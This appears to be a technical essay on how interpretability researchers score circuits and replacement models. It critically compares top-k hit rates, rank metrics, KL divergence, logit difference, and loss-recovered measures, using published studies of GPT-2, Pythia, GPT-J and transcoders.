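The repaired circuit may lose more correct answers than the first test indicated. On a further 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than the half point the search was meant to allow. The circuit also still misses 56 of the 225 errors.

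## Top-k and rank

Top-1 accuracy gives the same score to a circuit that ranks the right answer second and one that ranks it 20,000th. Rank and the top-k hit rate (Hit@k) distinguish the two. Studies of factual recall use both, partly because a model often ranks the right answer near the top but not first.

### What a larger k forgives

A circuit passes Hit@10 even if nine other tokens outscore the right answer, so it can score 100% on Hit@10 and still give the wrong answer every time we take its top token. A right answer ranked tenth can't have a probability above 10%, and it may have far less.

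Hit@10 supports the claim that the circuit ranks the answer in the top ten, which is weaker than the claim that it ranks the answer first. The weaker claim would be almost useless on IOI, because "Mary" and "John" are probably both in GPT-2 small's top ten on most prompts. A circuit could lose its whole preference for "Mary" over "John" and still score close to 100%.

Random guessing over the whole vocabulary is the wrong baseline for Hit@10 when a question has few plausible answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a random guess passes only once in 5,000 tries, so even modest scores look impressive. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained small networks to read the usual colour of an object from the activations of six language models. These networks ranked the right colour in their top ten for 82% to 88% of objects. Networks trained on randomly shuffled colours did at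 least as well, at 88% to 99%, because listing the common colours is enough to pass.

### Averaging ranks

Suppose one circuit ranks the right answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5,000 on five prompts, and another ranks it 2 on all five.

| Summary | 1, 1, 1, 1, 5000 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | What it supports a claim about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rank | 1,000.8 | 2 | How far the answer falls on the worst prompts |
| Median rank | 1 | 2 | Where the answer stands on a typical prompt |
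| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.80 | 0.50 | How often the answer is at or very near the top |
| Hit@10 | 80% | 100% | How often the answer is among ten candidates |
| Top-1 accuracy | 80% | 0% | How often the circuit chooses the answer |

The second circuit scores better on mean rank and Hit@10, and the first scores better on the other three metrics. A single prompt accounts for almost all of the first circuit's mean rank. That prompt does not affect the median, which would still be 1 if a second prompt failed just as badly.

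The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average over prompts of 1 divided by the answer's rank. A fall from first to second lowers a prompt's score by 0.5, and a fall from second to 5,000th lowers it by slightly less than 0.5. An MRR of about 0.5 can mean that the answer is always second, or that it is first on half the prompts and ranked very low on the rest.

This ambiguity matters in Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They took the output of one MLP in GPT-2 Medium as the model recalled that Poland's capital is Warsaw, and substituted it for the outputs of the last six MLPs on nonsense prompts such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The model would normally continue with "China", but the vector pushed it towards "Beijing".

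Across countries, the capital's MRR rose from roughly 0.1 to 0.33, equivalent to moving from about 10th place to about 3rd. But the capital came first in only 21.3% of cases, and the vector had no real effect in about 37%. A similar vector for past tenses also raised the answer to the equivalent of about 3rd place, but the answer came first in only 7.8% of cases, and the vector had no real effect in 19%. Although their MRRs are similar, the capital vector seems to succeed or fail outright more often, while the past-tense vector seems to produce more near misses.

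### Knowledge circuits

In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits that recall facts, such as how to complete "The official language of France is". They studied GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large and TinyLlama, and their main results are for GPT-2 Medium. They counted a fact as stored in the model if the answer was among its top ten predictions, and used such facts to build one circuit for each of 14 relations. To build a circuit, they zeroed one connection at a time and deleted it if zeroing it lowered the log-probability of the right answer by less than a threshold. They then scored the circuits by Hit@10, on the facts used to build them and on held-out facts.

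| Type of knowledge | Relation | Connections | Circuit, building facts | Model, held-out facts | Circuit, held-out facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Antonym | 573 | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| Linguistic | First letter of word | 432 | 88% | 36% | 16% |
| Linguistic | Last letter of word | 230 | 72% | 76% | 76% |
| Commonsense | Category of object | 102 | 68% | 64% | 52% |
| Commonsense | Colour inside fruit | 433 | 20% | 93% | 13% |
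| Commonsense | Place of work | 422 | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| Factual | Capital city | 451 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Factual | Country of landmark | 278 | 60% | 16% | 36% |
| Factual | Language of country | 329 | 100% | 16% | 75% |
| Factual | Person's native language | 92 | 76% | 50% | 76% |
| Bias | Religion from name | 423 | 50% | 42% | 42% |
| Bias | Age from occupation | 413 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bias | Gender from occupation | 226 | 66% | 100% | 66% |
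| Bias | Birthplace from name | 276 | 57% | 7% | 57% |
| | Average | | 73% | 44% | 47% |

The main result is that less than 10% of the model's graph keeps over 70% of its performance. This fits the results on the facts used to build the circuits, where the model averages 98%. On held-out facts, the circuits do slightly better than the model on average, but the results vary widely by relation. The circuit is ahead on five relations, behind on four and level on five, and its score differs from the model's by an average of 24 percentage points in either direction.

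Yao and colleagues suggest that the circuits sometimes outperform the model because other components add noise. Their search also favours this outcome, because it deletes any connection whose removal makes the right answer more probable. The gains may therefore show that useful information is present, but they also mean that the circuit behaves differently from the model.

Some of the held-out scores are hard to interpret. The appendix lists all 24 capitals and all 24 national languages as top-ten hits for GPT-2 Medium, yet the model scores 0% on the held-out capitals and 16% on the held-out languages. Different prompts might explain this. The samples are also tiny. If half of the 24 languages were held out, the rise from 16% to 75% would be from 2 correct answers out of 12 to 9.

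Selecting questions by Hit@10 is a lenient test of knowledge. GPT-2 Medium passes on 510 of 513 questions about which instrument a person plays and 317 of 318 about which professional sport, but on only 57 of 821 about a person's occupation. The model may know very little about the individual musicians and athletes, since a list of common instruments or sports would pass nearly every time. The study's random circuits score zero on every relation, but they don't rule this out. A better baseline would be a fixed list of the ten most common answers to each kind of question.

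But selecting facts by Hit@10 also makes the test harder in one respect, because it includes facts whose answers rank ninth or tenth in the model's list, and a slight disturbance can push those answers out of the top ten. When the model starts at 100%, a circuit cannot score higher than the model.

### The same headline under top-1

The published Hit@10 scores only set an upper limit on top-1 accuracy. On the facts used to build the circuits, the circuits' average top-1 accuracy can't exceed 73%. Suppose the model ranks the right answer first on 60% of these facts. The headline result would be compatible with circuits that do so on 55%, keeping 92% of the model's top-1 accuracy, or on 5%, keeping 8%.

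The headline result therefore supports the claim that small circuits often rank the right answer near the top, but not that they answer 70% as many questions correctly as the model does. Selecting facts by top-1 would also remove from the sample those for which the model ranks a wrong answer first.

Given "The official currency of Malaysia is called", the model in one of Yao and colleagues' examples answers "Malaysian" instead of "Ringgit", and they analyse this as a hallucination. But their selection rule would count the same fact as stored knowledge if "Ringgit" is in the final top ten.

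Members of the same group used Hit@10 again in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (Ou, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which trained models on invented biographies and tracked how circuits for the new facts developed. They applied the metric to the first token of the answer and chose circuit sizes that kept over 70% of the model's performance. For GPT-2 Medium this took 20,000 connections, compared with at most 573 in the earlier study, though the facts and the search method were different. The first-token rule may be especially lenient for birth dates, because ten guesses cover most of the possibilities if the dates begin with the month.

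### Ceilings

A large k can also make a metric too easy to show differences between models or inputs. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task, all the Pythia models with at least 160 million parameters had the right word in their top five at least 99% of the time, so scores could differ by at most one percentage point between those models, or between rare and common words. Their top-1 accuracy was at least 92.9%, which allows differences of up to about seven points. Only the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, scored far below 100% on top-1, from 30.1% on the rarest words in the main tests to 67.0% on the most common.

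Even when intact models score near the maximum, their circuits may not, since a damaged circuit can still drop the answer from the top k. But if most circuits also score 99%, we can't use the metric to rank them. A ceiling can also make improvement appear to stop. Ou and colleagues found that Hit@10 rose during training until it approached its upper bound. After that, an answer could still move from tenth place to first without changing the score. Plotting the hit rate for several values of k, such as 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, avoids having to guess which one will be informative.

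### Reading the middle layers

Rank is particularly useful for following an answer as it develops inside a model. With the logit lens, we normalise the residual stream after any layer and multiply it by the unembedding matrix, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a score for every token at every layer.

In the middle layers, the right answer is usually still moving up the ranking. Its rank may improve from 10,000 to 100 while its probability stays close to zero and its top-1 score stays at exactly zero. Rank also doesn't depend on the overall scale of the logits, which can differ between layers. For example, doubling every logit changes the probabilities but not the ranks.

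However, equal changes in rank don't mean equal changes in the logit. If 50,000 logits follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, raising the logit of a token in the middle by 0.1 moves it past about 1,000 others. Near the top, the same increase may not move a token past any. Once the answer reaches first place, its rank can't improve. On the French-language prompt, Yao and colleagues found that "French" became the top token after the MLP in layer 17, and that its probability kept rising afterwards. Plotting both rank and probability shows the token's approach to the top and the growth in confidence that follows.

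The choice of scale for rank affects the layer at which the answer seems to appear. Suppose the answer's rank at five successive layers is 10,000, 1,000, 100, 10 and 1. A plot of rank shows about 90% of the improvement in the first step, a plot of reciprocal rank shows about 90% in the last step, and a plot of rank on a logarithmic scale shows four equal steps.

The choice between reciprocal and average ranks may explain part of a disagreement about how models recall facts. Merullo and colleagues plotted reciprocal ranks and described an abrupt switch from the subject of the question ("Poland") to the answer ("Warsaw") about two thirds of the way through the model. Yao and colleagues plotted average ranks and described a gradual improvement in the GPT-2 models and a sharper one in TinyLlama.

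The two studies also differ on whether the subject comes first. Yao and colleagues rarely found the subject clearly ahead of the answer at the last position, and its probability there was usually low. They suggest that the pattern Merullo and colleagues reported may not hold for all kinds of knowledge. But only Merullo and colleagues' prompts included a worked example, so the two studies may have observed different ways of reaching an answer. Merullo and colleagues had already found the mechanism only in one-to-one relations, such as countries and capitals. Their vectors for capitals and past tenses also worked less well in GPT-J, a larger model.

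### Top tokens and causal effect

The top tokens in a readout don't necessarily reveal what an internal signal does. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) averaged the outputs of a few attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving antonyms, then summed the averages to get a "function vector". Adding this vector to the model's activations makes the model perform the task without any examples.

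Decoding each vector through the unembedding matrix showed its top tokens. Those for the capital-cities vector included "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and those for the past-tense vector included past-tense verbs. The English-to-French vector decoded to nonsense, yet it produced the right translation 44.7% of the time, while the past-tense vector succeeded only 19.7% of the time.

Todd and colleagues then built new vectors to match each original vector's probabilities over its top 100 tokens. The probabilities matched very closely, but most of the new vectors worked much worse than the originals.

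| Task | Accuracy with original vector | Accuracy with vector rebuilt from top 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% |
| Capitalising a word | 70.5% | 5.7% |
| Capital cities | 83.2% | 58.1% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% |
| Plurals | 47.0% | 23.3% |

Without any vector, GPT-J averages 5.5% on prompts of this kind, so four of the six rebuilt vectors had little or no effect. Matching the entire vocabulary restored most of the accuracy for antonyms, capitalisation and French. The top 100 tokens therefore omitted information that the model uses.

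Nadaf extended the comparison to 12 tasks and six newer models, counting steering or decoding as successful if its accuracy exceeded 10%. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering with a vector succeeded but decoding with the logit lens failed at every layer, and in 3 the reverse was true. For capital cities in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, steering reached 88% accuracy, but the answer was in the lens's top ten for at most 5.6% of prompts. In 5 of the 10 cases where only steering succeeded, a small trained network could read the answer from the activations, so they contained it in a form that the unembedding matrix doesn't decode.

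The 88% and the 5.6% aren't directly comparable, though. Nadaf counted steering as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, but checked the lens only for the answer's first token, and in runs without steering. With steering, the capital was still in the lens's top ten for at most 7.8% of prompts. If this includes the last layer, where the lens shows the model's actual output, the capital was rarely among the ten most likely next tokens even when steering worked. Many of the successes must then have come from later tokens, or from spellings that weren't counted for the lens. Scoring the steered output and the lens on the same token would show how much of the gap remains.

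## KL divergence from the model's full output

The KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, while most of the metrics so far score a few chosen tokens. It also doesn't require specifying a correct answer in advance. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it a good metric for comparing a model's full output rather than its performance on one task.

### What the KL divergence counts

Let d(i) be the circuit's logit for token i minus the model's. We can then rewrite the formula from the worked example as

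KL = ln(Σ p(i) exp(d(i))) − Σ p(i) d(i)

For small changes, this is about half the variance of d(i), with each token weighted by its probability in the model.

Variance is the same for a rise and an equal fall, so KL divergence penalizes small changes in either direction about equally. In the worked example, raising Mary's logit by 0.5 gives a KL divergence of 0.016 nats, and lowering it by 0.5 gives 0.020. The gap between the two penalties grows for bigger changes, as with circuit C, but a circuit never scores better for exceeding the model's preference, although it can under the logit difference.

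### Which distribution comes first

Swapping the model and the circuit in the formula gives a different number, because the formula then weights each term by the circuit's probabilities instead of the model's. The table shows this for a two-token vocabulary.

| Model | Circuit | KL, model first | KL, circuit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 99% and 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 99% and 1% | 50% and 50% | 0.64 | 1.61 |

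KL(model ‖ circuit) penalizes the circuit more heavily for giving almost no probability to an option that the model gives substantial probability, while KL(circuit ‖ model) penalizes it more heavily for giving substantial probability to an option that the model gives almost none. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) compares the two directions as training objectives and describes the first as promoting full coverage of the target distribution and the second as focusing on its dominant mode.

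The order of the two distributions can change a comparison. Circuits C and D from the worked example both score 0.34 nats with the model first, although only C has the right top token. With the circuit first, C scores 0.15 and D scores 0.46, because D gives "the" a probability of 49% and the model gives it 11%. But putting the circuit first would also penalize a circuit much less for replacing a spread of plausible years with the single most likely one. Zhang and Nanda put the model first, as do Geng and colleagues.

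When the model's distribution is the first argument, the KL divergence is infinite if the circuit gives zero probability to any token to which the model gives a nonzero probability. The softmax never produces a true zero mathematically, but a computer may round a tiny probability down to zero. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* encountered this problem with Pythia-160M and left KL out of its main results, though its conclusions were much the same with KL.

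Rounding also distorts KL scores when researchers ablate one edge at a time. Each ablation barely changes the output, so the positive and negative terms in the sum almost cancel, and rounding errors can be larger than what remains. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) checked the edge scores that a circuit-finding library computes at its default precision. In three tests on GPT-2 models, 19%, 46% and 59% of the scores were negative or more than 10% off. Thousands were negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence. Computing the scores directly from the logits eliminated these errors.

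### Why ACDC minimises KL

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, which starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it replaces the signal with the one from a corrupted prompt. If this raises the KL divergence from the full model's output by less than a set threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

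When the search maximised the logit difference, it could find circuits that exceeded the model's own. On the IOI task, some small circuits reached logit differences above 15, while the model's was about 4.

Trying to match the model's logit difference instead of maximising it didn't work well either. In one early run, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 during the search, sometimes below the target and sometimes above it. Whether a matching rule keeps a component then depends on which side of the target the circuit is on when the search reaches that component. KL avoids this problem because its target, zero, is also its minimum. It also works for any next-token task without labelled answers. Conmy and colleagues call it the least flawed metric they tried.

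To test the choice, they compared the edges each search kept with those in published circuits, over a range of circuit sizes. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is expected from random selection. The task metric is the logit difference for IOI and docstrings and the probability difference for Greater-Than. Subnetwork Probing learns which components to keep, and HISP ranks components by gradients.

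| Search method | Objective | IOI | Greater-Than | Docstrings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | KL | 0.869 | 0.853 | 0.982 |
| ACDC | Task metric | 0.589 | 0.461 | 0.972 |
| Subnetwork Probing | KL | 0.823 | 0.806 | 0.937 |
| Subnetwork Probing | Task metric | 0.707 | 0.812 | 0.942 |
| HISP | KL | 0.789 | 0.693 | 0.805 |
| HISP | Task metric | 0.836 | 0.706 | 0.821 |

ACDC did far worse with the task metric than with KL on IOI and Greater-Than. The paper's text says the reverse was true on docstrings, but its figures support this only under zero ablation. The other two methods did slightly better with the task metric in five of six comparisons. The results are therefore good evidence for using KL in ACDC, but not in every search method. The published circuits are also an imperfect standard, since Conmy and colleagues expect them to include unnecessary edges and lack some important ones.

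KL helped ACDC only a little in finding harmful components. When ACDC maximised the logit difference, it never found the Negative Name Movers. With KL, it found them only at a very low threshold, in a circuit of 443 edges that also included many heads from outside the published circuit. But when Zhang and Nanda patched one head at a time, KL detected both Negative Name Movers, whether the researchers replaced the repeated name or added noise to it. With noise, however, KL also flagged a Duplicate Token Head as harmful, although that head normally helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise disrupted the head's usual behaviour.

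A search that minimises KL can also return a circuit that fails at the task. On docstrings, ACDC found a 34-edge circuit that was very similar to the published one but favoured wrong names on average, with a mean logit difference of −1.7, compared with 0.48 for the model. A lower threshold gave a 258-edge circuit with a logit difference of 0.58 and a KL divergence of 0.33 nats, compared with 1.2 nats for the 34-edge circuit.

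Some faster search methods, such as edge attribution patching (EAP), can't use KL divergence because they estimate the effect of ablating each edge from the gradient of the score in the intact model. KL divergence is at its minimum of zero there, so its gradient is also zero, and so is the estimated effect of every edge. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) solves this with EAP-IG, which averages gradients over blends of the clean and corrupted inputs.

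Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov tested EAP-IG on GPT-2 small with several objectives. On IOI, the circuits it found using logit difference levelled off at about 60% of the model's score, while those it found using KL did not. On a task about naming categories, such as "gems" for diamonds, EAP-IG with KL found a circuit that fully recovered the model's score, which circuits based on exact patching did not. They caution that the KL circuit may have scored so well because it left out important heads that harm performance.

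### The cost of counting every token

The main drawback of KL is that it also penalises changes irrelevant to the task. In Zhang and Nanda's example, one head boosts all names. A circuit that leaves out this head is less likely to produce a name at all, which KL counts as a failure. A search that minimises KL may therefore keep the head, even though it doesn't help choose between the names.

We can separate the two effects exactly by splitting the KL divergence into three parts:

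KL = KL(name or other token) + p(names) × KL(among the names) + p(others) × KL(among the other tokens)

Here p(names) and p(others) are the model's total probabilities for the two groups. The KL divergence within each group uses probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. Circuit A in the worked example has a KL divergence of 0.85 nats. Almost all of this comes from the first part, and the part for choosing among the names is exactly zero.

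The irrelevant parts can outweigh the relevant one in real circuits too. Suppose GPT-2 small gives Mary 49% and John 3%, and a circuit gives them 26% each but matches the model on every other token. This circuit can't do the task, yet its KL divergence is only 0.25 nats. Conmy and colleagues measured 0.44 nats for the published IOI circuit, which had a logit difference of 3.24, compared with the model's 4.11. Their prompts all came from one template, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that ranking by KL divergence could put a circuit that gives both names equal probability above the published circuit.

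One remedy is to compute KL among the candidate answers only. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) does this for a bracket-closing task, recording KL divergence both over the whole vocabulary and over just four closing-bracket tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. With only two candidates, the restricted version depends only on the model's and the circuit's logit differences. Like the logit difference, it ignores anything that boosts both answers equally, but it still penalises a circuit whose logit difference exceeds the model's.

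Other researchers add a reward for getting the task right. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) combines KL with a penalty that applies unless the right answer's logit exceeds a wrong answer's by a set margin. *S^3martCirc* (2026) adds a term that rewards a high probability for the right answer. On prompts where the model is wrong, these additions work against KL by rewarding the circuit for correcting the error instead of reproducing it. Circuits found using KL alone already fail to reproduce most of GPT-2 small's IOI errors, and a reward for right answers would probably make this worse.

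KL is sometimes also used as a substitute for accuracy. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) points out that if the model's probabilities are close to the true next-token frequencies, comparing a circuit with the model takes fewer samples than scoring the circuit on individual answers. The paper adds that this assumption may be unreasonable and that the two criteria may give very different results.

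### Ranking circuits of the same size

Geng and colleagues used four search methods to find the same-sized circuits mentioned in the worked example. They ran each method 30 times on IOI, Greater-Than, docstring and acronym-completion tasks, then compared every pair of distinct circuits from the same method and task. They measured KL and agreement with the model's answers on separate sets of 100 prompts, using resample ablation for both.

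The circuit with lower agreement had the better KL score in 13.2% of pairs from Edge-SP (a version of Subnetwork Probing that selects edges), 15.9% from EAP, 20.6% from ACDC and 24.4% from EAP-IG. The overall figure was 18.0%, or about 21% excluding pairs with equal agreement. Choosing at random would get about half of the remaining pairs wrong, so KL is informative but far from reliable.

Most of the mistakes were small. The average loss in agreement ranged from 0.9 percentage points for ACDC to 2.0 for Edge-SP, and the median over all the reversed pairs was 0.67. Geng and colleagues ran each test prompt with three different sets of replacement signals, so on most tasks 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. The loss was 5 points or more in only 36 of the 959 reversed pairs.

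The study's appendix also reports logit difference and probability difference scores for the same pairs. The table gives the share of pairs in which each score favoured the circuit with lower agreement, calculated for each task by adding up the appendix's counts.

| Task | KL | Logit difference | Probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 22.2% | 16.0% | 20.7% |
| Greater-Than | 14.1% | 16.6% | 9.0% |
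| Docstrings | 21.5% | 19.9% | 28.8% |
| Acronyms | 7.0% | 6.6% | 5.9% |
| All pairs | 18.0% | 16.4% | 17.6% |

KL, the logit difference and the probability difference are about equally reliable overall, but they differ more on individual tasks. The logit difference does best on IOI, where the choice is between two names. The probability difference does best on Greater-Than, where many answers are right. When a score picks the wrong circuit, the average loss is 1.4 points for KL, 1.3 for the logit difference and 2.0 for the probability difference.

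On ten small models that researchers had built to contain known circuits, the logit difference ranked the wrong circuit higher in 21.7% of pairs, compared with 8.7% for KL divergence and 7.4% for the probability difference. Agreement among all three metrics doesn't guarantee the right choice. Across three types of ablation on the four language-model tasks, all three ranked the wrong circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons.

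### Restoring the model's own signals

Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to ablation. Two circuits may react differently to the replacement signals, so the one that is disrupted less can get the better KL score even if it reproduces the model's behaviour less well.

To test this explanation, they selected 100 pairs in which KL had favoured the wrong circuit on both sets of prompts, with a loss of at least 0.5 points. Half came from the language-model tasks and half from the purpose-built models. They then restored some of the model's own signals outside the circuits, at the same locations for both circuits in a pair, and recalculated KL. They tried up to 50 selections of locations per pair. In 96 cases, at least one selection made KL favour the right circuit on both sets of prompts. Restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough in 60 cases.

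The experiment shows that the ranking can depend on the signals that a circuit receives from outside. But 96 out of 100 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each pair had up to 50 chances to change order. The second set of prompts guards against selections that work only on particular prompts, but it doesn't show that the restored signals correct the ranking rather than disturb it. Geng and colleagues didn't repeat the procedure on pairs that KL had ranked correctly, which would have been a useful control. If it often reversed those too, the result would mainly show that close rankings are fragile. They also didn't compare their selections with matched random ones.

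They also didn't remeasure agreement after restoring the signals, so the "right" circuit in each pair is still the one that agreed more with the model when the replacements were in place.

### What "worse" means here

The study's standard of comparison, agreement, is also a score for an ablated circuit, so if the replacement signals distort KL, they may distort agreement too. In a reversal, two imperfect measurements give conflicting results, and agreement isn't necessarily the more reliable one.

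Even without any distortion, the two metrics can disagree because they measure different things. In the worked example, circuit D has a lower KL divergence than circuit B, although only B has the right top token. B gives Mary a probability of 37%, compared with 83% in the model, and spreads much of the rest over tokens to which the model gives low probability. D is therefore the worse circuit for reproducing the model's answer, though it may be better for reproducing its whole prediction.

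In the IOI results, switching from KL to the logit difference, which ignores all tokens except the two names, reduces the share of reversals from 22% to 16%. Counting other tokens therefore seems to explain some of KL's reversals but not most of them. The rest could come from ablation, from sampling noise, or from the difference between how large the gap is between the two names' logits and which name has the higher logit.

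Geng and colleagues accept that the two metrics needn't rank circuits in the same order, but say this matters only if following KL leads to substantial losses in practice. They defend agreement as a standard by noting that the known circuits in the purpose-built models score between 97.3% and 100% on it, and that scrambled circuits generally score lower. They acknowledge that a circuit can match a model's answers without containing the model's real mechanism, so they claim only that KL fails to identify the circuit with the better behaviour.

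This defence works best where the losses are large. When Geng and colleagues edited published Greater-Than circuits and computed KL under zero ablation, KL ranked the wrong circuit as better in 53% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points in agreement with the model. A few close calls can't explain a loss that large, but agreement was still measured under resample ablation, so the two scores differed in ablation method as well as metric. When both scores used resample ablation, the typical loss among circuits from search methods was two answers in 300. For most of those pairs, it is safer to conclude that the two circuits reproduced the model's answers about equally well than that the one KL ranked as better was clearly worse.

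## Scoring replacement models and extracted rules

A circuit keeps some of a model's own components and covers one task. Researchers also build substitutes for a model's components, or simple rules that imitate the whole model, and test them on ordinary text. In such text, there is no obvious second token to use in the logit difference, and nobody can list the acceptable answers at every position. Researchers usually score both by top-1 agreement with the model and by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the text.

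### Transcoders and replacement models

A single neuron in an MLP often responds to many unrelated things, so it's hard to say what it does. A transcoder is a separate network that takes an MLP's input and predicts its output. It typically has far more hidden units than the MLP has neurons, but training keeps nearly all of them at zero on any given token. Researchers call these units features and hope each one stands for something recognisable, such as the word "digital".

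In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. They built a replacement model by swapping all of a model's MLPs for the transcoder's predictions and leaving the attention heads running as usual. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token on average. The replacement model's top token matched the original's on 50% of prompts.

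The prompts came from ordinary text, but only from positions where the original model predicted the next token correctly with a probability below 80%. The 50% is therefore both top-1 agreement and top-1 accuracy, and it doesn't cover the original model's errors. The probability limit makes the test harder because it removes near-certain tokens, on which most replacement models would match the original. If half the tokens in a text were that easy, and the replacement model matched 95% of them and 50% of the rest, its agreement over the whole text would be about 73%.

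Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports that a cross-layer transcoder trained on GPT-2 small reached 59% token accuracy with 79 active features, and describes this as consistent with Anthropic's results. Whether it is consistent depends on the prompts, since 59% on unfiltered text would be a weaker result than 50% on Anthropic's harder selection.

Anthropic's transcoder predicted the MLP outputs with a normalised error of about 11.5%, but the replacement model's top token matched the original model's on half the prompts. The transcoder learned from the original model's activations, whereas each layer of the replacement model receives earlier layers' outputs, which already contain errors, so the errors can build up. Even a small error may change the top token on prompts where the original model gave its top tokens similar probabilities.

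### Adding the errors back

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a "local replacement model". They record the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction, and add it back as a constant. They freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation at their original values. The logits then match the original model's exactly.

The local replacement model matches the original model's output on that prompt by construction, so every metric that compares outputs gives it a perfect score. An untrained transcoder would get the same score, because larger error terms would make up the difference. An evaluation therefore needs to test how much the output depends on the error terms, and whether the local replacement model responds to changes as the original does.

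Ameisen and colleagues measure the effect of error terms with two scores, both based on a graph of how features influence one another and the output. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens instead of to error terms. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the most important nodes comes from features and tokens. The two scores give different impressions of how much the error terms matter on the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone".

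| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate one for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders have almost the same completeness score, but cross-layer transcoders have a much higher replacement score. Path length probably explains much of this gap. If errors supply a fifth of the input at every step, the share that comes all the way from the prompt is 64% after two steps and 41% after four. Paths through per-layer transcoders tend to be longer. In another example, they averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 2.3 for cross-layer transcoders.

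Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the original model on 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The graphs predicted the relative sizes of these effects fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. A feature's direct effect on another follows almost automatically from the fixed weights, so such tests are informative when they check the indirect effects.

They also made the same changes in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the resulting changes in activations pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The discrepancies grew with each layer, especially in the size of the changes. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on direction and considerably worse on size, although their replacement models had better top-1 agreement. Choosing a transcoder by top-1 agreement could therefore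 favor one that responds less like the original model.

### Loss recovered

The loss is the average of −ln p over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Many studies report how much of the loss a substitute recovers:

loss recovered = (ablated loss − substitute's loss) / (ablated loss − model's loss)

The ablated loss is the model's loss when the component is removed, often by setting its output to zero. Suppose the original model's loss is 3 nats, the loss with the substitute is 3.5 and the ablated loss is 12. The substitute recovers 8.5 of the 9 nats that ablation adds, or 94%. But perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rises from about 20 to 33, an increase of 65%. This is roughly the difference between choosing among 20 equally likely tokens and choosing among 33.

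The substitute's score also depends heavily on the ablated loss.

| Ablated loss | Loss recovered by the same substitute |
|---|---|
| 12 | 94% |
| 7 | 88% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 4 | 50% |

An ablated loss of 12 nats is worse than random guessing. A substitute that gave each of 50,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats, so it would recover 13% of the loss without predicting anything. A substitute with a loss of 7.5 nats would recover half, although its perplexity would be about 1,800.

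The loss also measures success at predicting the text, so a substitute can match the model's loss without matching its predictions. Suppose there are two possible tokens and two equally common contexts. The model gives the right token 80% probability in the first context and 20% in the second, and the substitute does the reverse. Their average losses are equal, so the substitute recovers 100% of the loss, but their top tokens differ in both contexts and the KL divergence is 0.83 nats.

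### Loss as training compute

A sparse autoencoder resembles a transcoder, but it reconstructs the activations at one point in a model instead of predicting an MLP's output from its input. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. Replacing the residual stream at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation. They object to this measure because zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a very poor reconstruction can score well.

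They prefer to estimate how much training compute a language model would need to reach the same loss. Loss falls fairly smoothly as compute grows, so a researcher can find the amount of compute at which an ordinary model matches the damaged model's loss. For GPT-4 with the autoencoder in place, that amount was 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, even though the same autoencoder looks nearly perfect on the other scale.

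If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, a rise from 3 to 3.5 nats corresponds to reducing compute to (3.5/3)^(−20), or about 5%, of the original. With an exponent of −0.1, the figure is 21%, so the conversion requires a good estimate of the scaling curve. Equal loss doesn't imply equal abilities, since a damaged large model and an intact small one may fail on different tokens. But the conversion avoids the arbitrary ablated baseline and reflects how much compute even small improvements take in very good models.

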